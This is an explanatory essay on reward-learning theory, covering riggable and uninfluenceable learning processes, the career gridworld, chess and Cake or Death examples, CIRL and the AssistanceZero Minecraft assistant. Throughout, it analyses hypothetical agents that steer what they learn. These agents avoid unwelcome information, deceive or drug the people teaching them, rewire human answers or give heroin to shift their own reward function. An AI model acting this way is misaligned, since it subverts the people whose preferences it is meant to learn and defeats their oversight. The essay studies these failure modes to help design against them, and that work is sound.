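Giving an agent a prior and a rule for updating it does not prevent the agent from steering what it learns. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. An observer can visit it in an hour and wants to know which side will be up an hour after that. A sensible observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for heads and then believes whatever they saw last. But an observer who can pick the coin up can turn it to heads. If heads means that one reward function is right and tails means another, an agent following this procedure can set its own goal while forming accurate beliefs about the coin.

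The same post gives a less obvious case, in which an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. There are two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI must work out which guard is truthful and, once it is certain, ask that guard and accept the answer. Until then, it does not have to update its goal. Suppose it is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty. A more powerful AI could use the delay to take control of the guard and force the answer "death".

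Rohin Shah, who summarised Armstrong and colleagues' work in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, attributes the problem to imperfect update rules. He imagines Alice, who has a real preference about fruit, and a robot that infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grip than bananas, so it throws away the bananas. Alice eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. With a rule that accounted for the missing bananas, the robot would have learned nothing from her choice. Shah thinks most reward-learning systems of the time could fail this way if they had powerful enough optimisers. He argues that training improves the part of the system that acts but not the update rule, so the acting part learns to manipulate the rule.

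### Choosing what is worse under every reward function

So far, the agents have gained by steering, at least by their own measure. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent may also accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. They change the career example by subtracting 1 from both reward functions if the child asks the mother. The scores are then:

| Reward function | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
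|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both rows, so a child with either goal already fixed would ask him. But for the child who is still "learning", the choice of parent also selects the row, so this child compares scores from different rows. Asking the mother leads to the banker function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, and would do so for any penalty below 9.

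Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does so relative to another if, for every reward function the process could select, its best possible result is worse than the other's worst. Uncertainty about the world cannot justify choosing the first policy, because the other does better however things turn out.

In Shah's version, a student, Sandra, needs to learn a project's deadline from her teacher, Trisha. Her best plan is to start work today, whatever the deadline is. But if she can talk Trisha into a later date, she may spend today doing that instead, even though this wastes a day under any fixed deadline.

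A reader's comment under *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more alarming case. An agent's designers want it to ask before doing anything to a person, so they make asking score 2 more than acting without asking under every possible reward function. The agent is considering whether to give someone heroin. If it gives the drug without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a function that scores giving heroin at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a function that scores giving heroin at −1 and asking at 1. The agent compares 5 with 1 and gives the heroin. The bonus for asking doesn't change the choice because it is smaller than the difference between the two reward functions.

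An agent can also steer what it learns after it has done the work. *Reward function learning*, a 2018 post, describes a robot that can cook or wash and can reach a lever that sets which of the two it should do. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, then walk over and set the lever to cooking. The walk produces no food and only serves to "justify" the pizzas. Another policy would have scored higher under both the cooking and washing reward functions.

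### The theorem on sacrificed reward

The problem extends beyond these examples. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but keeps the rule that selects among them. In the career example, "banker" would still select one function and "doctor" another, but the two functions could give different scores than before. The theorem allows only affine relabellings, which preserve averages, so relabelling an equal mixture of two functions gives an equal mixture of their relabelled versions.

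One half of the proof shows that an unriggable process never leads to a sacrifice. Suppose policy π₁ is certain to beat policy π₂ under every reward function. For each function R, choose a number g(R) that is lower than anything π₁ could score on R and higher than anything π₂ could score on it. Take the simple case in which the expected final probability of each R, written P(R | π), is the same under every policy. Then:

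value of π₁ > Σᵣ P(R | π₁) · g(R)

= Σᵣ P(R | π₂) · g(R)

> value of π₂

The middle step relies on unriggability. Since π₁ has the higher value, an agent that maximises value will not choose π₂. Relabelling does not change this, because a relabelling that preserves averages turns an unriggable process into another unriggable process.

The other half of the proof starts with a riggable process and constructs the bad case. Such a process has a last point at which the agent's choice can still change the expected reward function. At that point, some action a leads to one expected function and another action a′ leads to a different one. The proof then picks new scores so that every new function scores a′ exactly 1 higher than a. Action a scores 1 under the function it leads to, and a′ scores 0 under the function it leads to. All other choices at that point score 0.

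For the child, a is asking the mother and a′ is asking the father:

| Relabelled function | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor | −1 | 0 |

The child gets 1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father, so it asks the mother. Yet asking the father scores 1 higher in both rows, as it did when asking the mother carried a penalty. The construction is always possible because the two expected functions differ, so the proof can give them different scores.

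### Why a riggable process need not lead to manipulation

The theorem guarantees that a bad set of scores exists, but they may be nothing like the ones a designer would use. If the penalty for asking the mother were 10 instead of 1, the child would score 0 by asking her and 1 by asking the father, so the child would ask the father, which is also the better choice under both functions. The process would be as riggable as before, since the choice of parent would still determine the career, but the child would sacrifice nothing. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* accordingly claims only that agents with such processes can "sometimes" follow policies that are worse under every reward function.

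With a riggable process, the updating rule no longer gives a general guarantee, so the designer has to check the specific reward functions and the agent's abilities. As the forum bot shows, an agent that behaves well with one set of abilities may start to steer what it learns when it gains new ones.

The reader who raised the heroin case proposed a different safeguard, in which the agent chooses by its current estimate of the reward function and updates that estimate only after seeing the result. If the agent gives equal weight to the two functions in that example, its expected reward is 2 for giving heroin and 4 for asking, so it asks. The reader suggested that such an agent could have a riggable process and "be safe anyway". But choosing by current estimates also made the naive agent in Cake or Death avoid its programmer. The heroin agent asks only because its designers gave asking a bonus,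 and without one it would have no reason to seek information. Someone also replied under the post that the current estimate itself depends on the agent's earlier actions.

Avoiding rigging altogether may require giving up too much. *Reward function learning* observes that processes based on human feedback are generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues expect the same of almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running, so the designers of an unriggable process must settle a great deal in advance. The 2018 post suggests that people might accept a little rigging in return for other benefits, and recommends research on how to measure and limit it. The theorem doesn't provide such a measure, because it only distinguishes processes by whether the agent can steer them, regardless of how much.

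### Two parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether a standard training method would find these policies. They built a gridworld, four squares wide and three high, based on the career example. The agent starts in the middle row. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies directly north of the starting square and a stethoscope directly south. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

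The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it gets fixes its reward function. If it never asks, each function keeps a probability of 0.5.

The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries by trial and error. Each of the 36 states combines one of the 12 squares with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). The agents explored at a rate of 0.1, and episodes lasted at most ten steps. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up and plotted the average value of the resulting policies.

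*Reward function learning* warned that Q-learning can fail with riggable processes, because the value of an early action may depend on a reward function that the agent settles only later. The gridworld avoids this problem because the penalty per turn is the same under both functions, and the larger rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, when the agent's belief can no longer change.

For comparison, the researchers trained a counterfactual learner, which optimises the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. That policy was to walk east to the mother, so what she would say determines this learner's goal, even if it never visits her. The researchers also treated her answer as correct when judging both agents.

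They tested two riggable cases. In one, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". In the other, both always say "doctor". The rules of the gridworld give the following values for the ordinary agent's main options, as measured by the reward function it would end with:

| Route | Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Both say "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the money | 4.9 | 4.9 |
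| Straight to the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the mother, then fetch the matching object | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask the father, then fetch the matching object | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the parents disagree, the ordinary agent learns to visit the mother, come back and take the money. The trip takes five turns and scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The ordinary agent makes its pointless check even if it can predict the mother's answer, because its reward function becomes "banker" only if her answer is part of its history. The detour is certain to lose reward, since it scores 0.4 less than going straight to the money under both the banker function (9.5 against 9.9) and the doctor function (−0.5 against −0.1).

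When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent doesn't ask. Asking either parent would commit it to the doctor function, under which it could score at most 0.7. If it stays undecided and takes the money, it scores itself 4.9 (half of 10, less 0.1 for the turn). But the correct function is the doctor function, which gives nothing for money, so the agent's true score is −0.1. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

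This is the sophisticated Cake or Death problem again, with money in place of the three deaths. Going straight to the money is the best possible route under the banker function, so refusing to ask, unlike the pointless check, does not sacrifice reward with certainty. An agent can therefore fail badly without doing anything that is worse under every reward function.

The gridworld is small enough to work out all these values by hand, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often larger systems would behave this way. But it does show that an agent can learn to deceive or to avoid questions through ordinary trial and error, without anyone programming it to. The refusal would also be hard to spot from the agent's own score, because the agent scored 4.9, while the counterfactual learner, which did what the mother would have asked, scored only 0.9.

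## Why it is not enough that the agent cannot shift the average

An agent with an unriggable learning process cannot change the reward function it expects to end with, so it never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function. But it may still be able to choose which reward function it gets in which circumstances, and that can be enough to reverse what the process learns.

### Losing at chess on purpose

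Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides both its side and its reward function. On heads, the agent plays white and gets the white function, which scores 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and gets the black function, which scores 1 minus the white function's score. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions. The swap doesn't affect which side it plays, so on heads it still plays white but now scores 1 if white fails to win.

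The agent gets the white function on heads if it doesn't swap and on tails if it does, with probability 0.5 either way. The same is true of the black function, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it wins 60% of its games and never draws, its expected score is 0.6 without the swap. With the swap, it can resign on the first move and score 1.

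The agent's score depends on whether its reward function matches the side it plays. Unriggability fixes how often each function comes up but not how the functions are matched to sides. The theorem on sacrificed reward doesn't help here either, because the two functions always add up to 1, so no policy can be worse than another under both.

The same trick works on people. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, considers an agent that thinks two utility functions equally likely and learns which is right from people's answers. It could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that works out what people are going to say and rewires them to say the opposite. Both plans keep the expected probability of each function at 0.5, as an ordinary question would. The second plan does so only because the agent starts at 0.5. If it had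 expected people to choose the first function with probability 0.7, reversing their answers would lower this to 0.3. Random rewiring can preserve the expected probabilities from any starting point, because the robot can choose each answer with the probability the agent already gives it.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents* explains that an agent may want random answers because randomising can serve as a kind of artificial learning when real learning is slow or incomplete. In the earlier dinner example, a robot that doesn't ask its guest anything serves dish A and expects a score of 5. If it can instead toss a coin and treat the result as settling which dish is right, it will always serve the "right" dish, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. But the coin has nothing to do with what the guest wants. The dish matches the guest's preference only half the time, so the guest gets an average of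 4, compared with 5 if the robot had served A without tossing the coin.

*Learning and manipulating learning* points out that under an unriggable process, the agent cannot change the expectation of its reward function but may be able to change the variance. Honest learning also changes the variance, because a good question replaces doubt with near certainty. A condition on the expectation therefore does not distinguish an agent that asks a good question from one that chooses its reward function by coin toss.

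### News the agent would rather not hear

A second problem arises when a statement mixes facts about values with facts about the world. Armstrong returns to the agent from Cake or Death, which gives each of its two utility functions a probability of 0.5. This time it can make three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which thing it can make three of, but it will find out before it acts. If it learns nothing else, it will make three of that thing, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

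Now suppose a reliable source tells the agent that "the moral value is the hard one". Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will know that this option is also right, so it will make one and score 1. An agent that expects to hear this sentence therefore has a reason to avoid hearing it. If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, it would expect to score 3 and so have a strong reason to ask.

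The sentence treats cake and death symmetrically, so hearing it leaves the probability of each at 0.5 and satisfies conservation of expected ethics. The agent's choice shows up only if we look at the easy and hard cases separately:

| Probability that cake is right | If cake is easy | If death is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks and hears the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent doesn't ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

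*Value learning*, an earlier forum post, describes a version in which the agent gets one attempt at a single cake or a single death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that picks at random expects 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, but after hearing that true morality requires the hard task, it can expect at most 0.1. The post suggests that such an agent would much rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker.

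Readers of the post doubted this. One pointed out that people who learn that a plan will pay 0.1 instead of 1 don't wish they had stayed ignorant, let alone that they had killed whoever told them. The author agreed about standard Bayesian agents but thought that agents which update their values may behave differently. He compared them to a child who takes a cookie without asking his mother, because he knows she would forbid it but thinks it is wrong only once she has said so.

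Both sides are right about the agents they have in mind. Suppose the moral option is a fixed fact and the agent has no idea which of the two sentences it will hear. It will ask, because asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and not asking is worth 1.5. If the agent can predict that it will hear the bad news, it already believes that news and expects to score 1 whether or not it asks. An agent gains by avoiding the news only if it can predict the news without believing it.

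### Conservation given every fact

Armstrong's repair is to apply conservation of expected ethics within each case as well as on average. For every utility function u, every action a and every fact x, he requires that

E( P(C(u) | x, a) ) = P(C(u) | x)

In other words, if the agent also knew x, its actions still could not shift the expected probability of u. For example, if x is "death is easy", the probability that death is right becomes 0 when the agent asks, so it must also be 0 when the agent doesn't ask. The agent will make the hard option either way and gains nothing by not asking.

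The rule also forbids the swap in chess, because if the coin lands heads, the probability of the white function is 1 without the swap and 0 with it.

The rule can't apply to literally every fact. When the kitchen robot heard "coffee", it rightly gave tea a probability of about 0.08 after the neutral question and 0.27 after the leading one. If x were "the user says coffee", a learner that behaved perfectly would violate the rule. The version in *Value learning* avoids this by covering only events that are independent of the agent's actions. Armstrong suspected that his rule might be too strong and that designers might have to restrict the facts it covers. He also didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied it.

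Fixing this problem brings back the causal requirement. Let x be a complete description of the environment, including how people would respond to anything the agent might do. Given x, the probability of each reward function must be the same whatever the agent does. These probabilities are the η in the definition of an uninfluenceable process. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* accordingly describes such processes as unriggable given all background information about the universe.

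### Two parents who might disagree

The career example shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and that the two answers are independent. There are then four equally likely environments: BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. Whichever parent the child asks, it is equally likely to end with the banker function or the doctor function, so the process is unriggable.

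Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that the learning process is influenceable. They assume that some η gives the probability of each reward function in each environment.

1. If the mother says "banker", the environment must be BB or BD, and these are equally likely. The child is now certain of the banker function, so ½ · P(banker | BB) + ½ · P(banker | BD) = 1. No probability can exceed 1, so P(banker | BD) = 1.
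2. If the father says "doctor", the environment must be BD or DD, and these are equally likely. The child is now certain of the doctor function, so by the same reasoning P(doctor | BD) = 1.
3. Both functions would then have probability 1 in BD, which is impossible. No such η exists.

When the parents disagree, nothing in the environment makes either career the right one until the child decides whom to ask. The process is unriggable only because the child doesn't know which parent would recommend which career.

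*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post, argues that this kind of balance is unstable because it requires BD and DB to have exactly the same probability, and almost any extra information will upset that. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker". With banking worth 10 and medicine 1, as before, asking her is now worth 10 and asking the father 5.5. If the diary shows that she would say "doctor", asking her is worth 1, so the child asks the father instead. The process has become riggable because the child learned something true and relevant.

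If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would do no harm. The child would learn from it that both parents would give that answer, and so could not use it to choose between them.

### An equivalent learner

Although unriggable processes can be influenceable, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is a corresponding uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments. Under both processes, the agent expects the same observations after any given history and action, and any given complete history leads to the same expected reward function. The proof works by allowing every deterministic environment, meaning one in which the agent's actions fully determine what it observes.

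For the two parents, the original four environments are enough. Write B for the banker function and D for the doctor function. The construction starts from the child's initial average, ½B + ½D. Hearing "banker" would move this to B, a change of ½(B − D), and hearing "doctor" would move it by the same amount in the other direction. The construction then adds up the changes for both parents' answers, including the answer the child never hears:

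| Environment | Constructed reward function | Score with B = 10 and D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 B − 1/2 D | 14.5 |
| BD | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | 5.5 |
| DB | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 D − 1/2 B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD. The average of the two reward functions is B, and the average score is 10, as in the original process. If she says "doctor", the average function is D and the average score is 1. Each environment now has its own reward function, which the child cannot change.

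Armstrong and colleagues give another set of functions that also works: 2B in BB, 2D in DD and 0 when the parents disagree. So we can't tell from a process's expectations what, if anything, the agent is learning about.

Sometimes the construction needs environments that could not exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then both answers are revealed. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in, so BD would again have to favour both careers. To avoid this, the proof adds twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. It sets their probabilities so that the child expects the same observations as before.

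### Is the equivalence any comfort?

Two learning processes with the same expected reward functions give every policy the same value, so they have the same optimal behaviour. If the original agent's best plan is to manipulate its learning process, the equivalent agent will do the same things. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an unriggable learner is as good as one that is discovering a fact.

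In the chess example, an equivalent uninfluenceable process can be built with a ghost that has already chosen the white or black reward function, each with probability 0.5. If the agent doesn't swap, the ghost makes the coin land so that the agent plays the side that function favours. If the agent swaps, the ghost makes the coin land the other way. As in the original process, the agent sees heads and tails equally often, and each sequence of events leads to the same reward function. In the ghost's world, swapping changes which side the agent plays but not its goal, so choosing to play the side it wants to lose is sensible. In the real world, the coin flip doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so swapping reverses the agent's goal.

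The equivalence therefore makes the bad behaviour look like learning but does not remove it. An agent can count as uninfluenceable relative to a prior that includes ghosts, or with a reward function nobody intended, such as 3/2 B − 1/2 D. The causal condition protects people only if the agent's model describes the actual world and a fact they care about determines the reward function.

### What the wrong parent costs

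The gridworld experiment measures the difference. When all four environments are equally likely, the ordinary agent learns to ask the father because he is closer than the mother, though the researchers treat her answer as correct. Reaching him and then the right object takes three turns, so the agent scores either 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2 by its own measure. The counterfactual learner asks the mother, which takes five turns, and averages 5.0.

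The ordinary agent does much worse when judged by the mother's answer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree, but when they disagree it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and do equally well.

| Agent | Independent parents, by its own measure | Independent parents, by the mother's answer | Parents who always agree |
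|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.2 |
| Counterfactual | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The ordinary agent gives up half of its true score to save two turns, which are worth 0.2. It would have done better to go straight to the money without asking anyone. That has a true average of 4.9, because the mother would say "banker" half the time. The agent learns nothing about her answer from the father's, but it treats his as final and so gives up the money whenever he says "doctor".

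The figure of 2.45 depends on the researchers treating the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent's true score would have been 5.2. *Reward function learning* gives a similar example in which the choice of authority is less arbitrary. A robot can ask either an adult or an infant what to do. Although the process is unriggable, the robot asks the infant, who is closer but answers at random.

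The causal condition would not by itself make the robot ask the adult. The same post points out that "ask the infant" is uninfluenceable if the designer makes the infant's answer the fact that determines the reward function. "Learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite" is also uninfluenceable. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain from the start that it should maximise how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that reward function, but it still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

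## Writing the causal model so that preferences stay upstream

A designer can meet the causal condition by giving θ no incoming arrows in the agent's causal model of the world. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that plans with such a model a direct learner. It tries to maximise the reward function its users intend, which it cannot observe, and treats what they say and do only as evidence about that function. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the output of an implemented reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, and may gain by altering that program. A direct learner has no such incentive because its goal isn't to maximise any program's output.

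### Direct learning, arrow by arrow

The diagram of a direct learner covers several time steps. Each step has a state of the world, an action, a reward and some data from the user, such as an answer or a correction. The solid arrows run:

- from each state and action to the next state, because the agent's actions change the world
- from θ to the user's data at every step, because what people say depends on what they want
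- from each state and action to the next step's data, because what people say also depends on the situation and on what the agent asks
- from θ and the state to the reward, because the reward is the score that the intended function gives to that state

Dotted arrows run from the states and data to the agent's later actions. No arrow leads into θ.

The agent's actions still affect the data, so it might seem to have a reason to slant them. Everitt and colleagues rule this out with three assumptions, each of which says that certain arrows are missing:

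1. The data affect the world only through what the agent does with them.
2. θ does not affect how the world changes, so the data carry no information about that.
3. The reward does not depend on the data.

The dinner robot shows what can go wrong when any one of them is missing. Suppose the cook overhears the guest's answer and starts on that dish. The answer now changes the world directly, so the robot may prefer whichever answer gets the cook to make something useful. Or suppose guests who want B tend to leave early. Their answers then help the robot predict who will stay, so it may press guests for answers to plan the seating. Finally, if the robot earns a point whenever a guest says "thank you", it has a reason to extract those words from people who aren't grateful.

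Under the first and third assumptions, every path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions. By the rule for such paths, the agent can have only one reason to influence the data: to make them more informative. Under the second assumption, the data can be informative only about θ. A direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them better evidence of what its users want. This goal can still lead to unpleasant methods, as with the robot that might interrogate its guests.

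A correct direct learner scores each imagined future with the beliefs about θ it would hold by the end of that future, which is premise 4 of the original argument. Direct learners are easy to program wrongly, and Everitt and colleagues warn against inferring a best guess of θ from the data so far and using it to score every imagined future.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare agents in a small gridworld with rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. Its users want diamonds but not rocks in the goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

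Two squares hold the weights that the implemented reward function gives to rocks and to diamonds. Stepping on either square flips its weight between −1 and +1. The user stands on another square and sets both weights to their intended values if the agent visits. At the start, the implemented function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

An optimal standard agent sets both weights to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one of each there, it gets a reward of 2 per step under the implemented reward function but 0 under the intended one. An optimal direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. It gains nothing by flipping the weights, because a weight it set itself is not evidence of what the user wants. If the world also contained an untrustworthy source of updates,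 the learner would not change its estimate of θ in response to them.

These are deductions about perfect planners, not results of training. They also depend on the learner already knowing which source to trust, and somebody has to put that knowledge into its model.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The main published scheme with this structure is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution behind the draw. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions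 and θ.

The CIRL game fixes θ before anyone acts, so no action can change it. CIRL therefore meets the causal condition by definition, but this does not show that human preferences are also fixed in advance.

The CIRL robot has one fixed goal, to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted that person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies can be found by solving a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. The robot can therefore act optimally knowing only the current state and its posterior for θ.

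An example with office supplies shows that the human has a reason to teach the robot. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At either end of that range, 92 items of the favoured kind are worth as much as 51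 of each.

A robot that expects people to do whatever is best for them at the time will misjudge people who are trying to help it learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to try to help the robot learn.

Everitt and colleagues class CIRL as direct learning, but it doesn't satisfy all three of their assumptions. In CIRL, the human's actions are data about θ, but they also change the state and enter the reward. The robot may therefore want the human to do something simply because it is useful, such as fetching a part that the robot can't reach. The robot still can't change θ, so it has no reason to make the human want something easier. But it no longer follows that the robot can only want the data to be more informative.

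### Assistance games in Minecraft

Researchers now often use the broader name "assistance games" for games of this kind. Early versions had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. At the start of each game, the program picks a house from a collection and shows it to the human but not to the assistant. Both players then place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. An action scores 1 point if it brings the structure closer to the chosen house and loses 1 point if it takes the structure further away.

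The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The PPO assistant could build a house when it knew the plan but helped little when it didn't. Without knowing the goal, it placed most blocks wrongly at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

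They tested each assistant in 1,000 games with a simulated human and houses that it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

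The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true goal and not on human feedback. Their experiment shows that an agent can learn to play such a game well on a large scale, but it doesn't test whether the causal assumption is true of people, because the game gives the assistant no way to make the player want a different house. The program that runs the simulated games contains the house plan, so it can calculate the true reward for training. Outside such a game, nobody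 can calculate rewards from people's true preferences, so a learner has to rely on its model of how people behave.

### Why the agent cannot learn its own likelihood

A direct learner needs a prior for θ and a likelihood, and the designer has to supply the likelihood. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn the likelihood from data within its model, because it never observes θ or the rewards that follow from θ.

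Suppose 60% of a robot's guests tell it "A". Perhaps 60% want A and everyone answers truthfully. Or perhaps only 20% want A, and half of the others say "A" to be polite, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. More answers would not help the robot tell which is true. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion under Armstrong's 2016 post on CIRL. People who act as though they like apples may like them, or they may be irrational in a way that makes them act as though they do.

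The usual solution is to assume that people choose well but imperfectly. In the most common version, the probability of a choice *c* from a set of options C is:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · reward of c under θ) / Σ exp(β · reward of each option in C under θ)

β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a number of this kind in a navigation experiment in which a simulated human showed a robot where the rewards lay. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly good but not perfect. When it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. When it expected perfection, many different reward functions would produce the same route under that assumption, so the demonstration couldn't show which was right.

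The formula also requires the robot to know which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

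Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in gridworlds where a robot had to reach a goal and might cross lava on the way. For every type of mistake they tried, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs often didn't shift enough to change its plan. But a few mistakes did serious harm. In one case, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the human had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. This small error gave the robot badly wrong beliefs about the reward. In the worst cases, the human picks the best of a few poor options, while the robot thinks the human also had other options, all of which are actually better. The robot then infers that the chosen option is one of the best and becomes more confident in the opposite of the truth.

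Data that the agent has tampered with cause another problem. Everitt and colleagues note that the formula describes people pursuing their goals, but that a corrupted message may not resemble such behavior.

### When good predictions make a learner manipulative

A wrong likelihood does not by itself give an agent a reason to manipulate anyone. The earlier robot overrated the leading question but had no reason to prefer it to the neutral one. It would have a reason if it used one model to predict answers and another to interpret them.

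Suppose the robot has served many dinners and correctly predicts that the leading question will always get the answer "A". It still interprets answers with the likelihood its designer wrote, which treats every answer as 90% reliable. It is certain that it will hear "A" and then give A a probability of 0.9, which makes serving A worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The neutral question is worth only 7.2, so the robot asks the leading question.

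| Robot | Value it expects from the neutral question | Value it expects from the leading question | What the guest gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts and interprets correctly | 7.2 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Predicts and interprets with the same wrong model | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 or 5, depending on which it asks |
| Predicts correctly, interprets wrongly | 7.2 | 9 | 5 |

The third robot has no arrow from its actions to θ either. It breaks premise 2 because it uses one set of probabilities to predict an answer and another to update on that answer. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for A and expects to end with 0.9, which violates conservation of expected evidence. The third robot differs from the second only in making better predictions, and those predictions give it a motive to manipulate.

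Taylor described this design while trying to work out what kind of agent Armstrong had in mind. With P for the predictive model and Q for the interpretive one, the agent scores an action *a* as:

score of a = Σ P(answer | a) · Σ Q(θ | answer, a) · (value of the outcome under θ)

The first sum runs over the possible answers and the second over the values of θ. In her example, an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that someone likes heroin. Giving it to them is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. The AI assumes that people report their likes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. If the AI uses only this model, giving heroin has an expected value of −1 and provides no extra information, so the AI doesn't do it. But if a separate model correctly predicts that anyone who has had heroin will say they like it, the AI expects its probability that the person likes heroin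 to rise from 0.4 to about 0.73. Giving heroin then has an expected value of about 2.3, so the AI gives it to them.

Taylor objected that this is not how CIRL works and that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Paul Christiano, who had found only two ways to build a manipulative Bayesian learner, agreed that using two models would be odd. A learner normally uses a single model, in which people's values are one of the hidden causes of their behaviour.

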